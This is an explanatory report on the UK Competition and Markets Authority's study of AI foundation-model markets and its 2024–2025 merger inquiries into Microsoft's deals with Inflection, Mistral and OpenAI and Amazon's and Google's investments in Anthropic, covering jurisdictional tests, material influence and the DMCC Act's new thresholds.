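# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's scrutiny of AI foundation models and partnerships

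## The CMA's review of foundation models, 2023 to 2024

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces UK competition and consumer law, which includes reviewing mergers and investigating markets that seem to work badly. In May 2023 it began to study foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data and can then adapt them to many tasks. The CMA later used merger law to examine five deals between large technology companies and AI developers, and blocked none. Since 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the DMCC Act) has also let it regulate the products through which AI reaches users, such as Google search.

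Much of the CMA's reasoning depends on which firms control each layer of the market. The lowest layer is compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run a model. Nvidia was the main supplier of the chips in 2023, and most developers rented them from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Developers also need data, and staff who know how to train models. They build the model in an expensive stage called pre-training, often followed by fine-tuning, a much cheaper step that adapts the model to a task or a style of answer. Above the models are the platforms that offer them to businesses, such as Amazon's Bedrock, and then the applications through which the public uses them. Some firms work at a single layer, while Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its search engine, and so works at every layer.

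### The merger test

When firms at different layers began to invest in one another, merger law was the obvious tool. The CMA can review a deal only if it meets the Enterprise Act 2002's three conditions for a "relevant merger situation".

A merger situation requires two or more enterprises to cease to be distinct, which happens when they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so it need not be a company. Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, where one firm can materially influence another's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, where it can determine that policy without owning a majority. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means more than half of the voting rights. An investor that moves up a level can create a new merger situation, even if it has held shares for years.

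The deal must also be large enough in the UK. According to LexisNexis' *UK merger control*, in 2024 this meant either that the target had UK turnover above £70 million or that the merging firms both supplied some good or service and together had a 25% share of its supply. A young AI developer with few British sales does not meet the turnover test, so the CMA has to find something that both parties already supply in the UK.

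The last condition is that, if the deal has already gone through, the CMA must act within four months of completion or of the date when the main facts became public, whichever is later.

Firms do not have to notify the CMA of a merger, but the CMA can open a case on its own initiative. The threshold in phase 1 is fairly low, since the CMA must refer a deal to phase 2 if it believes that "it is or may be the case" that a substantial lessening of competition has resulted or will result, according to *UK merger control*, a guide by the law firm Ashurst. In phase 2, it investigates in detail whether the deal has caused or will cause that harm. The CMA can accept remedies the parties offer in either phase, but it can impose its own or prohibit the deal only in phase 2.

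The DMCC Act has since changed the thresholds. The turnover threshold is now £100 million, and the share of supply test applies only if one of the businesses has UK turnover of at least £10 million. The CMA's *Mergers how they are investigated* also lists a new hybrid test that can apply even if the firms' activities don't overlap. One firm must have a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other need only have a presence in the UK. According to Ashurst, the government announced in October 2025 that it would consult on making the material influence and share of supply tests more predictable.

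### The 2023 report

The CMA opened the review on 4 May 2023, after the government had asked regulators in a white paper to consider how they could support the development of AI. In the launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA recalled that early optimism about the internet and smartphones had been followed by concentrated market power. It left safety, copyright and data protection to others. It also ruled out a detailed assessment of chip supply, a decision it partly reversed within a year.

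The CMA published its full report, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), on 18 September. It had consulted over 70 developers, business users, academics and other parties, and it used a Stanford University database to count 160 models. Of these, 68 were open, meaning that anyone could obtain their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Google and its DeepMind laboratory accounted for 51 of the models, and OpenAI for 18. The count is weak evidence of competition because it includes both research prototypes and commercial products. The CMA looked for systematic figures on usage or revenue that would show who was leading the market, but found none.

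The CMA found that data was not yet much of a barrier to entry, because several well-known models, including GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA, had been trained entirely on freely available sources. However, some researchers expected developers to run out of good public text within three years, after which privately owned data would matter more. Search companies already had an advantage, because website owners want to appear in search results and so are less likely to block a search engine's crawler. One party estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the same standard as search companies' data would cost tens of millions of dollars.

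Compute was the harder problem. Estimated training costs ranged from about $1.3 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 to over $100 million for GPT-4. A developer without its own data centres could pay a cloud provider's on-demand price, with no guarantee that chips would be available, or commit for one to three years, often after a wait of six to nine months. It could also form a partnership with the provider to get lower prices and a better place in the queue, but only a few developers had managed that. Fine-tuning an existing model was much cheaper, and researchers had adapted LLaMA into usable chatbots for between $100 and $600. But this approach depends on good pre-trained models continuing to be released for free, and one prominent contributor told the CMA that it intended to stop releasing them.

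Funding and skilled staff were scarce, but new companies could still get them. Industry hired 65% of new AI PhDs in 2021, up from 41% ten years earlier, at salaries universities could not match. The French start-up Mistral AI raised $113 million four weeks after it was founded.

The CMA described two possible outcomes without forecasting which would occur. In the good one, several independent firms compete to produce leading models, and new entrants can get the inputs they need. In the bad one, a handful of firms control those inputs, keep their models closed and set unfair prices and terms. The outcome depends on questions the CMA could not settle in 2023, such as whether models must keep growing to stay competitive and whether most customers need the best model. If a cheaper model is good enough for a task like sorting customer reviews, a firm can enter the market without spending $100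 million.

Further up the chain, the CMA worried about foreclosure, which means shutting out rivals by refusing or degrading something they need. A developer may sell its model to companies whose products compete with its own. Cutting them off pays only if the developer's extra profit from its own product exceeds the licence income it gives up. In 2023 firms were still working out how to charge for AI, so nobody could calculate this with much confidence.

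The CMA drew seven principles from this analysis and set them out in a press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. After more meetings in Britain and the United States, it settled on six in April 2024.

| Principle | Proposed in September 2023 | Confirmed in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Ready access to inputs; powerful partnerships and integrated firms should not reduce others' ability to compete |
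| Diversity | A lasting range of business models, open and closed | A range of business models, types of model and ways of releasing them |
| Choice | Enough choice for businesses over how they use models | Choice for businesses and consumers, who can switch without lock-in |
| Flexibility | Freedom to switch between models or use several | No longer a separate principle; switching comes under choice |
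| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | The same, and no use of partnerships or integration to insulate firms from competition |
| Transparency | Information about the risks and limits of what models produce | Information about benefits and risks |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for outputs to consumers | Every firm in the chain takes responsibility for what it controls |

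### April 2024: from curiosity to concern

The CMA's tone had changed by 11 April 2024, seven months after the report. In a press release that day, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA had been "curious" when it started the review but now had "real concerns".

Some developments in between looked healthy. In the longer of its two April papers, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), the CMA counted over 120 new models, which brought the world total above 330. It classed 52 of the new models as open-source and 21 as closed or limited, but these add up to only 73, so they give only a rough proportion. Google and Anthropic had released models that, by their own tests, matched or beat GPT-4. Small models were improving fast, and some could run on a laptop. Intel, AMD and the big cloud companies had all released or announced chips to compete with Nvidia's, although buyers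 of Nvidia's H100 reportedly still faced waits of up to a year.

The CMA worried about the position of a few firms across the layers. In the shorter paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it identified an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. These firms held scarce inputs, the main routes to customers, or both, so they were able to harm competition. They also had a motive, because AI might disrupt markets, such as search, in which some of them were already dominant. The CMA described three linked risks.

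One risk is that firms with critical inputs restrict access to them. A cloud provider that also trains models could favour its own developers, or its partner's, when chips are scarce. It might do so to hold back a rival model or to protect an older business such as search, since a competitor that cannot train a capable model cannot build a new kind of search engine on it. But a provider that turns a developer away loses a large customer. The CMA had heard complaints that bigger companies got priority access to compute. Its more direct example of restriction concerned data. In 2023 it had cited press reports that Microsoft had raised the price of its Bing search index and told the operators of rival chatbots to stop using it.

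Another risk is that a firm that owns an operating system, an office suite or a search engine could use it to steer customers to its own AI model, by pre-installing the model, bundling it, or making competing ones work less well. Microsoft was then putting its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and Bing. Such a firm has an incentive to do this to keep its users, and the incentive grows if usage produces data that improves the model, because each new user then makes it easier to attract more. It remained unclear how strong this effect was. Two parties told the CMA in 2023 that it hardly mattered, as developers could not feed users' responses straight back into a model, while a company with many users said it had seen no diminishing returns from such feedback. However, ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history even though OpenAI had almost no existing customers to sell it to.

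The third risk was partnerships, which connect the other two. A company that supplies a developer with chips and also controls its route to customers can bargain for exclusive access to the model, information about future plans, and perhaps a say in what the developer builds. It may want to neutralise a possible competitor before anyone can tell whether the developer would have become one. The CMA said it would be most concerned where a partner already had power over an important input or a downstream market, where the models were highly capable, and where one side gained influence over the other's decisions. It added that some arrangements fell outside merger law and that firms might have designed some of them to do so.

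The figure of 90 counts relationships without weighting them by money or importance, and the CMA accepted that it had to judge each on its facts. The total also does not distinguish between developers that deal with several rival clouds and those tied to one. Several of the links in the paper appear non-exclusive. Mistral had agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic had taken money from both Google and Amazon. But Microsoft's cloud was the only outside platform that offered OpenAI's models.

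The CMA "urged" firms to follow the principles, which are not legally binding. It also promised to use its existing powers and others it expected to receive. It would step up merger reviews of AI partnerships, partly to find out which kinds merger law covered, and was already looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. A separate investigation into cloud services would consider the effect of AI on that market. The CMA would also take foundation models into account when it chose its first targets under the bill that became the DMCC Act, and it named compute, mobile devices, search and office software as candidates. The same bill would let it fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law. The CMA also promised a separate paper on chips, which it had set aside a year earlier.

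### The case for partnerships

There is a reasonable argument that partnerships between incumbents and AI developers keep the market open. Pre-training costs too much for most start-ups, chips are scarce, and the incumbents are the companies with money and chips to spare. The CMA conceded that partnerships "may be an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers". Some parties to the 2023 review had gone further and called a compute partnership "critically important" to anyone who wanted to build a model. Suppliers also benefit in ways unrelated to excluding rivals. They learn how developers use their hardware and can test new chips with them, as Amazon was doing with the image company Stability AI.

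The funding figures that the CMA collected in 2023 support this argument and the opposite one about equally well. OpenAI had raised $11.3 billion, and Anthropic and Inflection AI $1.5 billion each; all three had Microsoft, Google or Nvidia among their prominent investors. Cohere and Adept, for which the CMA listed only financial investors, had raised a little over $400 million each, and Stability AI $89 million. Large technology companies were therefore funding the most serious challengers. But developers may no longer have been able to become serious challengers without them, in which case a developer's independence depends on the terms of its contract. Merger review can assess that independence deal by deal, at least for the deals that merger law covers.

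An authority that intervenes too readily may also do damage. A cloud provider that expects a long inquiry every time it backs a start-up may put the money into its own laboratory instead, leaving one fewer competitor. The CMA wanted to avoid this, and cited clarity for businesses as one of its reasons for reviewing more deals.

### After April 2024

The CMA's concerns were partly tested in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with freely available weights that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and cost far less to use. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund and had no American cloud partner. Its success is evidence against the fears that only the incumbents and the companies they backed could build leading models, and that good open models would stop appearing. It is weaker evidence against the concern about compute, because DeepSeek trained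 on Nvidia chips. It does not address the concern about distribution, because the developer of a cheap and capable model still has to reach people who already use Word or Google every day.

Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (February 2025) reports that smaller British organisations still struggled to get compute, data and skilled staff, and were confused about how the various regulations fit together. Its complaints about regulation call for caution because Open Loop is a programme backed by Meta, one of the six firms in the web of partnerships the CMA described, but its finding on access to inputs matches the CMA's own.

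The CMA largely stopped publishing its analysis of the market after spring 2024. That July, it joined the European Commission and the two US competition agencies in a statement on generative AI, which echoed the April findings, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). The CMA had also promised a further update for autumn 2024. In December 2025, the review's case page listed neither that update nor a paper on chips, and the last entry in its timetable was the technical report of 16 April 2024. The CMA said on the page that it was still monitoring AI markets, was building this work into its other activities, and might publish more "from time to time".

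## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, and the Mistral and Anthropic investments

On 24 April 2024, 13 days after its chief executive spoke of "real concerns", the CMA invited comments in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) and in a similar inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with Mistral. By the end of November it had ruled on both, and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The CMA found that only the Inflection deal was a relevant merger situation, although Microsoft had mainly hired Inflection's staff and had not bought the company.

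### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. By early 2024 it had trained its own foundation models and was offering a free chatbot, Pi, which it promoted for its emotional intelligence. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's staff, who turned out to be almost the whole team. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the deal had these parts:

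- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the great majority accepted.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- In return for a further payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- It agreed to lend Inflection some of its former staff for technical support during a transition.

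Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. Inflection kept Pi and ownership of its technology, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. The CMA withheld the sums involved from the published text.

### Whether hiring a team can be a merger

Microsoft argued that it had not gained control of any enterprise. It considered the hiring ordinary recruitment because individuals had resigned from Inflection and accepted individual offers, no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. It said the staff and the licence were "bare assets" that did not amount to a business, and that the licence only allowed the recruits to use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Microsoft added that Inflection could still develop Pi and license its technology to anyone, while the people who had moved now worked on Microsoft's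 own chatbot, Copilot.

In the 2015 SeaFrance case, which concerned the assets of a ferry company that had stopped trading, the Supreme Court distinguished buying a business from buying "bare assets", where the buyer gets no more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring staff separately. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft got more than it could have bought piece by piece on the open market and, if so, whether that was because the assets had previously worked together at Inflection. It also looked for economic continuity, meaning that at least part of the old business carries on under new ownership or control.

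The CMA answered yes to both questions. Microsoft had acquired a team with existing projects, priorities and ways of working, which could start work on Microsoft's products at once. The team had then continued at least Inflection's consumer work. An enterprise can be just part of a business's activities, so the result did not depend on whether Inflection kept the rest. The CMA also thought that staff were the core of any model developer, because the technology soon goes out of date without people who can improve it. It concluded that the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise by themselves. The licence reinforced this finding, and the computing clusters were not necessary to it.

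The order of events is the CMA's best answer to the argument about individual choice. Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection had signed the waiver, which was a condition of the offers. Companies competing for staff in the ordinary way do not first settle with the employer. The evidence for continuity is harder to judge. The CMA relied on Microsoft's board papers and on what Suleyman told Inflection's staff on the day of the announcement, but it blacked out nearly all the quotations, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the team's work at Microsoft resembled its earlier plans.

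The CMA's merger guidance of December 2025 cites Inflection as an example of a team hire that counts as a merger. It says that a group of employees and their know-how may be an enterprise if they enable a particular business activity to continue. But the guidance describes the case a little more cautiously than the CMA did in 2024, saying that the core team, its know-how "and the accompanying licensing arrangements" would have been sufficient. A company that hires a whole team without taking a licence may therefore have some room to argue that the hire is not a merger. Microsoft had little reason to challenge the CMA on this point in court, since the CMA cleared the deal.

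### Counting visits to chatbots

The deal also had to be large enough. Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. The CMA has wide discretion in applying this test, and the product it chooses need not correspond to a market in the economic sense. It chose chatbots, and measured their shares by UK visits to their websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. Microsoft provided the figures, which came from the web-traffic company SimilarWeb and covered 14 chatbots.

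The CMA published the results as ranges. ChatGPT had 60% to 70% of the visits, while Copilot and Pi had no more than 5% each. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since its first investment in 2019. The combined share was therefore 60% to 70%, including an increment of 0 to 5% from Pi.

On this measure, Copilot and Pi together had at most 10%, far short of the 25% required, so the threshold could be reached only by including ChatGPT's share. But the CMA was still investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and said it had reached no view on whether merger law covered that partnership.

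Microsoft objected that engineers have no market share, and that Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA replied that the enterprise had supplied chatbots through Pi before the deal and did so through Copilot afterwards, so Pi's visits just before the deal were the best available measure. Microsoft also complained that the data left out mobile apps, chat features inside other software and some smaller chatbots. The missing chatbots, at least, are very unlikely to have changed the result. To bring a 60% share below 25%, they would have needed about 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 chatbots in the data combined.

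The CMA met the four-month deadline only by extending it. It added 20 working days by agreement, and also added the period from 9 May to 12 June because the parties had not complied with formal requests for information.

### Why the CMA cleared the hiring

The CMA then considered whether there was a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in the worldwide markets for consumer chatbots and foundation models. In each market, it asked whether the loss of Inflection as a rival would allow Microsoft to raise prices, or to lower quality and innovate less.

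Pi was a weak rival. It ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots, well behind the ninth, and its traffic barely grew between January and April 2024 while many competitors' rose. Microsoft regularly tracked other companies in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection. The CMA accepted that Pi's general abilities were broadly comparable to those of many competitors, so Pi could pose a special threat only through its emotional intelligence. But nobody had an objective way to measure it, several competitors were not concentrating on it, and others thought that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had it too.

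Inflection had hardly begun doing business with companies. It planned to supply them with a model that used much the same technology as Pi and that it could fine-tune to their needs. One potential customer told the CMA that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could provide comparable qualities, such as personality, and another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out.

Inflection's potential was harder to assess. The CMA can object to a loss of innovation without proving that the smaller company's future products would have succeeded. But it thought Inflection was unlikely to have grown into a stronger competitor, because rivals could copy any feature that users came to value and Inflection would have struggled to win customers from them.

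This conclusion is in tension with the finding on jurisdiction. The team was valuable enough to count as a business by itself, and two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers as its main advantage, but the CMA found that the company lacked strong innovation capabilities compared with its competitors. Both findings can be true, because a talented team with few users may achieve more inside Microsoft than outside it. But in that case, the deal mattered more because it strengthened Microsoft than because it removed Pi as a competitor. The CMA did not examine the strengthening of Microsoft as a separate harm, even though its own review had identified skilled staff as a scarce input.

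### Mistral: a small stake and a cloud contract

The Mistral case was much simpler. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) records that the case formally opened on 16 May 2024 and closed the next day. Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and to offer its main commercial models there. Microsoft had also bought €15 million of a €120 million issue of Mistral's convertible bonds, which would turn into shares if Mistral held another funding round. At Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft would have owned less than 1% of the company, with no board seat and no special veto.

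Any influence therefore had to come from the contracts. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a contract to supply compute or distribute models can give material influence if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can influence its commercial policy. Exclusivity or limits on how the developer may sell its technology would suggest dependency. Mistral was not that dependent on Microsoft. Azure provided a modest part of the compute Mistral had under contract, and customers could also get its models from Amazon's Bedrock, the data company Snowflake and Mistral itself. The contracts also did not require Microsoft's consent to Mistral's commercial decisions.

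The outcome was favourable to both companies, but the test worried some observers. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called it so vague and broad that almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer would be suspect. The criticism was fair, since the CMA had not said how much reliance was too much. Its 2025 guidance is more specific. One example is a target that must buy all or much of an important input from its investor, cannot easily get it elsewhere, and could lose it by pursuing a policy the investor dislikes. Another is a contract that gives the investor a say over strategic decisions. Economic dependence is not enough if it gives the investor no such power.

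### Two investors in Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had taken much larger sums. Amazon invested $4 billion in notes that could convert into non-voting shares, paying $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's own chips to build and run future models. It also committed to offering its models on Bedrock over the long term and licensed them for use in Amazon's own services. These arrangements were non-exclusive. Amazon gained the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues.

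Amazon denied that any of this gave it material influence over Anthropic. The CMA thought that cloud contracts and consultation rights could in principle contribute to such influence, but it closed the case on 27 September 2024 without deciding whether they did here. It did not need to decide, because the deal was too small to qualify for review. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million. The CMA also tried various ways of describing and measuring what both companies supplied, and none gave them a 25% share.

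The CMA took the opposite approach with Google on 19 November 2024. Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic and notes convertible into more of them. It also supplied Anthropic with compute and offered Claude on its own platform, Vertex AI, with neither arrangement exclusive. A side letter gave Google consultation rights similar to Amazon's. The two companies had signed the first version of the letter in October 2022. According to *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's investment.

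The CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, so it did not have to decide whether the share of supply test was met. Google had no votes and no seat on Anthropic's board. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and might want different things from Anthropic, and some, including Amazon, had considerable expertise. Anthropic also had other suppliers of compute, routes to customers and sources of money. The companies' internal documents showed a great deal of contact between them, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

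These documents strengthen the decision because they show how the relationship worked in practice. They are not conclusive on their own, since an investor can have material influence without using it. The reasoning also does not apply well to Amazon, because part of the case for Anthropic's independence from Google was that Amazon was its primary cloud provider. The CMA never decided how much influence that position gave Amazon.

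The CMA's figures from the Inflection case suggest that Google and Anthropic's combined share of supply would have been close to the 25% threshold. In April 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini had 10% to 20% of UK visits and Anthropic's Claude had 5% to 10%, which gives a combined share of 15% to 30% on that measure. The CMA said that it had no jurisdiction over Google's partnership with Anthropic or Microsoft's with Mistral in their "current form", so it could review them again if the terms change.

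### The thresholds since January 2025

The DMCC Act has since made it harder for a large investor to avoid review when its target is small in Britain. The Act introduced a hybrid test, which depends mainly on the larger company's size. Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* explains that the test is meant to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one before it can become a rival. The test also covers deals between companies at different layers of a market.

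The other company needs only a link to the UK. Under *Part 3 Mergers* of the Enterprise Act, a company has this link if it is a UK legal entity, carries on some of its activities in the UK, or supplies anyone there. Sidley's *Antitrust/Competition Update* (2025) notes that the deal need not increase the larger company's share of supply.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic shows what difference this makes. The table applies the current rules to the facts in the 2024 decision.

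| Condition | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least material influence | Non-voting notes, cloud contracts and consultation rights | Undecided |
| Target's UK turnover above £100 million | Anthropic's did not exceed £70 million | No |
| Combined share of at least 25%, with an increment | The CMA found no suitable description of goods or services | No |
| Hybrid test: investor's share at least 33% | The CMA gave no figure, but can choose any reasonable description, such as a type of online retail or cloud service | Probably (inference) |
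| Hybrid test: investor's UK turnover above £350 million | Amazon's worldwide turnover was $575 billion in 2023; the CMA gave no UK figure | Almost certainly (inference) |
| Hybrid test: target's link to the UK | Anthropic had UK sales in 2023 | Yes |

If these inferences are right, the CMA could not have closed the Amazon case on the grounds of size, and would have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence and, if so, whether the deal might substantially lessen competition. The new test would probably have simplified the Inflection case too, because Microsoft could have met it through an established product, so the CMA would not have needed to count ChatGPT. It would have made no difference to the Mistral and Google decisions, which depended on control.

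The new rules do not apply to the original investments, because they exclude deals completed before 1 January 2025 (A&O Shearman, *Merger control reforms*). But later investments can reopen the question. If an investor acquires control through several transactions within two years, the CMA may treat them all as having happened on the date of the last one.

The CMA could have jurisdiction over a deal similar to Inflection's today and still decide not to open a case. It now gives priority to deals with distinct effects in the UK and is more willing to leave global markets to other authorities, and it treated both markets in the Inflection case as global. However, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the CMA's mergers intelligence committee, which looks for deals to investigate, is actively considering whether deals meet the hybrid test.

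## Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and both Microsoft and the CMA accepted that it could materially influence OpenAI's policy. The CMA nevertheless decided on 5 March 2025 that it had no power to review the partnership, because Microsoft had acquired its influence too long ago and the CMA did not believe that Microsoft had since gained control of OpenAI.

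### The terms

OpenAI began as a non-profit research organisation. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary, which the non-profit controlled and which capped investors' returns. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024.

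Microsoft's investment gave it few formal powers. Its vetoes mostly covered matters on which any financial investor wants protection, and it had no seat on the board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements omitted this right.

Microsoft's commercial rights were much stronger. OpenAI had to get all its compute from Microsoft and host its models only on Azure. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions. OpenAI kept the same rights for itself, and sole rights to any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most work. Each company paid the other a share of its revenue from the technology. OpenAI still decided which models to build and what research to pursue.

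The CMA was mainly worried about foreclosure. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it could keep OpenAI's models from its rivals in cloud services, office software and operating systems. Microsoft was already strong in these markets, access to good models was becoming important in them, and many customers thought OpenAI's were the best. The partnership might also deprive other cloud companies of an important customer for AI chips, and Microsoft and OpenAI competed directly in models and chatbots. The CMA never tested these concerns, because it first had to establish jurisdiction.

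### Why the case turned on de facto control

The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and that the deadline for reviewing that change had passed. It would therefore have jurisdiction only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The CMA had twice before decided not to investigate the partnership. In 2019 it saw no reason to, because the AI industry was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023, Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements. ChatGPT was about two months old and Microsoft was investing ten times as much as in 2019, but the CMA again decided not to investigate. It reasoned that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this. It also could not combine the transactions of July 2019 and January 2023, because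 the rule that allows this covers only transactions made within two years of each other.

The case shows how merger law can miss influence that grows in steps. The CMA accepts that material influence ranges from barely significant to just short of control. An investor can therefore reach the bottom of that range while a developer is too small to attract attention, wait four months, and then gain far more influence without creating anything the CMA can review. There is no suggestion that Microsoft planned this. The DMCC Act's hybrid test probably would not have helped in 2019 either, because it requires the target to have a link to the UK. The CMA could avoid the problem by reviewing every early investment by a large technology company, but most of those reviews would be wasted on start-ups that never became important.

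Microsoft acknowledged in May 2024 that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This did Microsoft little harm in the OpenAI case, since the CMA could no longer act on the 2019 investment. In the Inflection case, however, the finding of material influence allowed the CMA to count ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's.

OpenAI's position changed during the inquiry. In December 2023 and May 2024, it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024, it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The CMA redacted the inputs and most of the examples. By then, OpenAI had a reason to stress Microsoft's power, because it was planning a restructuring and told the CMA in October that Microsoft had an incentive to use the plan to increase its influence. Both companies' submissions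 were partly self-interested, so the internal documents from before the inquiry are better evidence.

### Investment and the return of Sam Altman

The CMA opened the case because of events at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced it had hired him to run a new AI laboratory. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The next morning Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them. That evening OpenAI announced that it would bring Altman back and replace most of the board.

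The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the board. It was consulted on the new directors only through Altman, and its views were not decisive. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but it gave much of the credit to him, his executives and the staff.

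These two sources of pressure were linked, since the staff's threat was credible partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs. But Microsoft and the staff wanted the same thing, so the episode does not show that Microsoft could have imposed a decision the staff opposed. The short notice Microsoft received is also evidence against control, because a company that determined OpenAI's policy would probably have known that OpenAI's chief executive was about to be dismissed.

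The internal documents showed more influence than the formal rights suggested. Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. By the end of the inquiry, however, that position had weakened:

- Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023, and gave it up in July 2024.
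- The board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, and Altman was the only executive on it.
- OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, as well as Microsoft, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

### Compute

OpenAI's need for computing power had grown rapidly, and for years Microsoft was the only supplier it could use. The CMA found that this allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The companies' arrangements had also limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other cloud providers.

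On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have only a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This enabled Stargate, a project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that proposed to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres in the United States. At the same time, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure.

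OpenAI still had to run its application programming interface (API) exclusively on Microsoft's cloud. Businesses pay for the API so that their software can send requests to OpenAI's models and receive answers. The new terms therefore gave OpenAI more freedom in training models than in distributing them, although the CMA's main concern was rivals' access to the finished models. The CMA still thought that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence, but found that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft overall.

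### Intellectual property and commercial deals

The agreements also restricted what OpenAI could do with its technology, and some provisions required Microsoft's consent. The CMA found numerous relevant instances in the internal documents but redacted the details. Three are partly legible. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to collaborate with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. Around the same time, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into Apple devices, and Microsoft "seems to have been content" with a deal. In late 2024, OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA did not disclose.

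The CMA set these against cases in which OpenAI had acted independently. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers. In 2024 OpenAI added ChatGPT features that worked with Google's file storage service as well as Microsoft's. Both examples came from Microsoft, which had an interest in showing that OpenAI was independent, but they concern public products that anyone could check.

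The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut?*, concluded that such examples would be important in future cases about de facto control. Their value as evidence depends on whether the investor objected. OpenAI's deal with Apple is weak evidence of independence if Microsoft was happy with it, because a company that controls another may still let it make harmless decisions. OpenAI's launch of a product for Microsoft's customers is stronger evidence.

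### The decision and its weak points

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not control its commercial policy. The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction over the partnership "in its current form". It did not decide whether the partnership was large enough to qualify for review or whether it harmed competition, and said its conclusion "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

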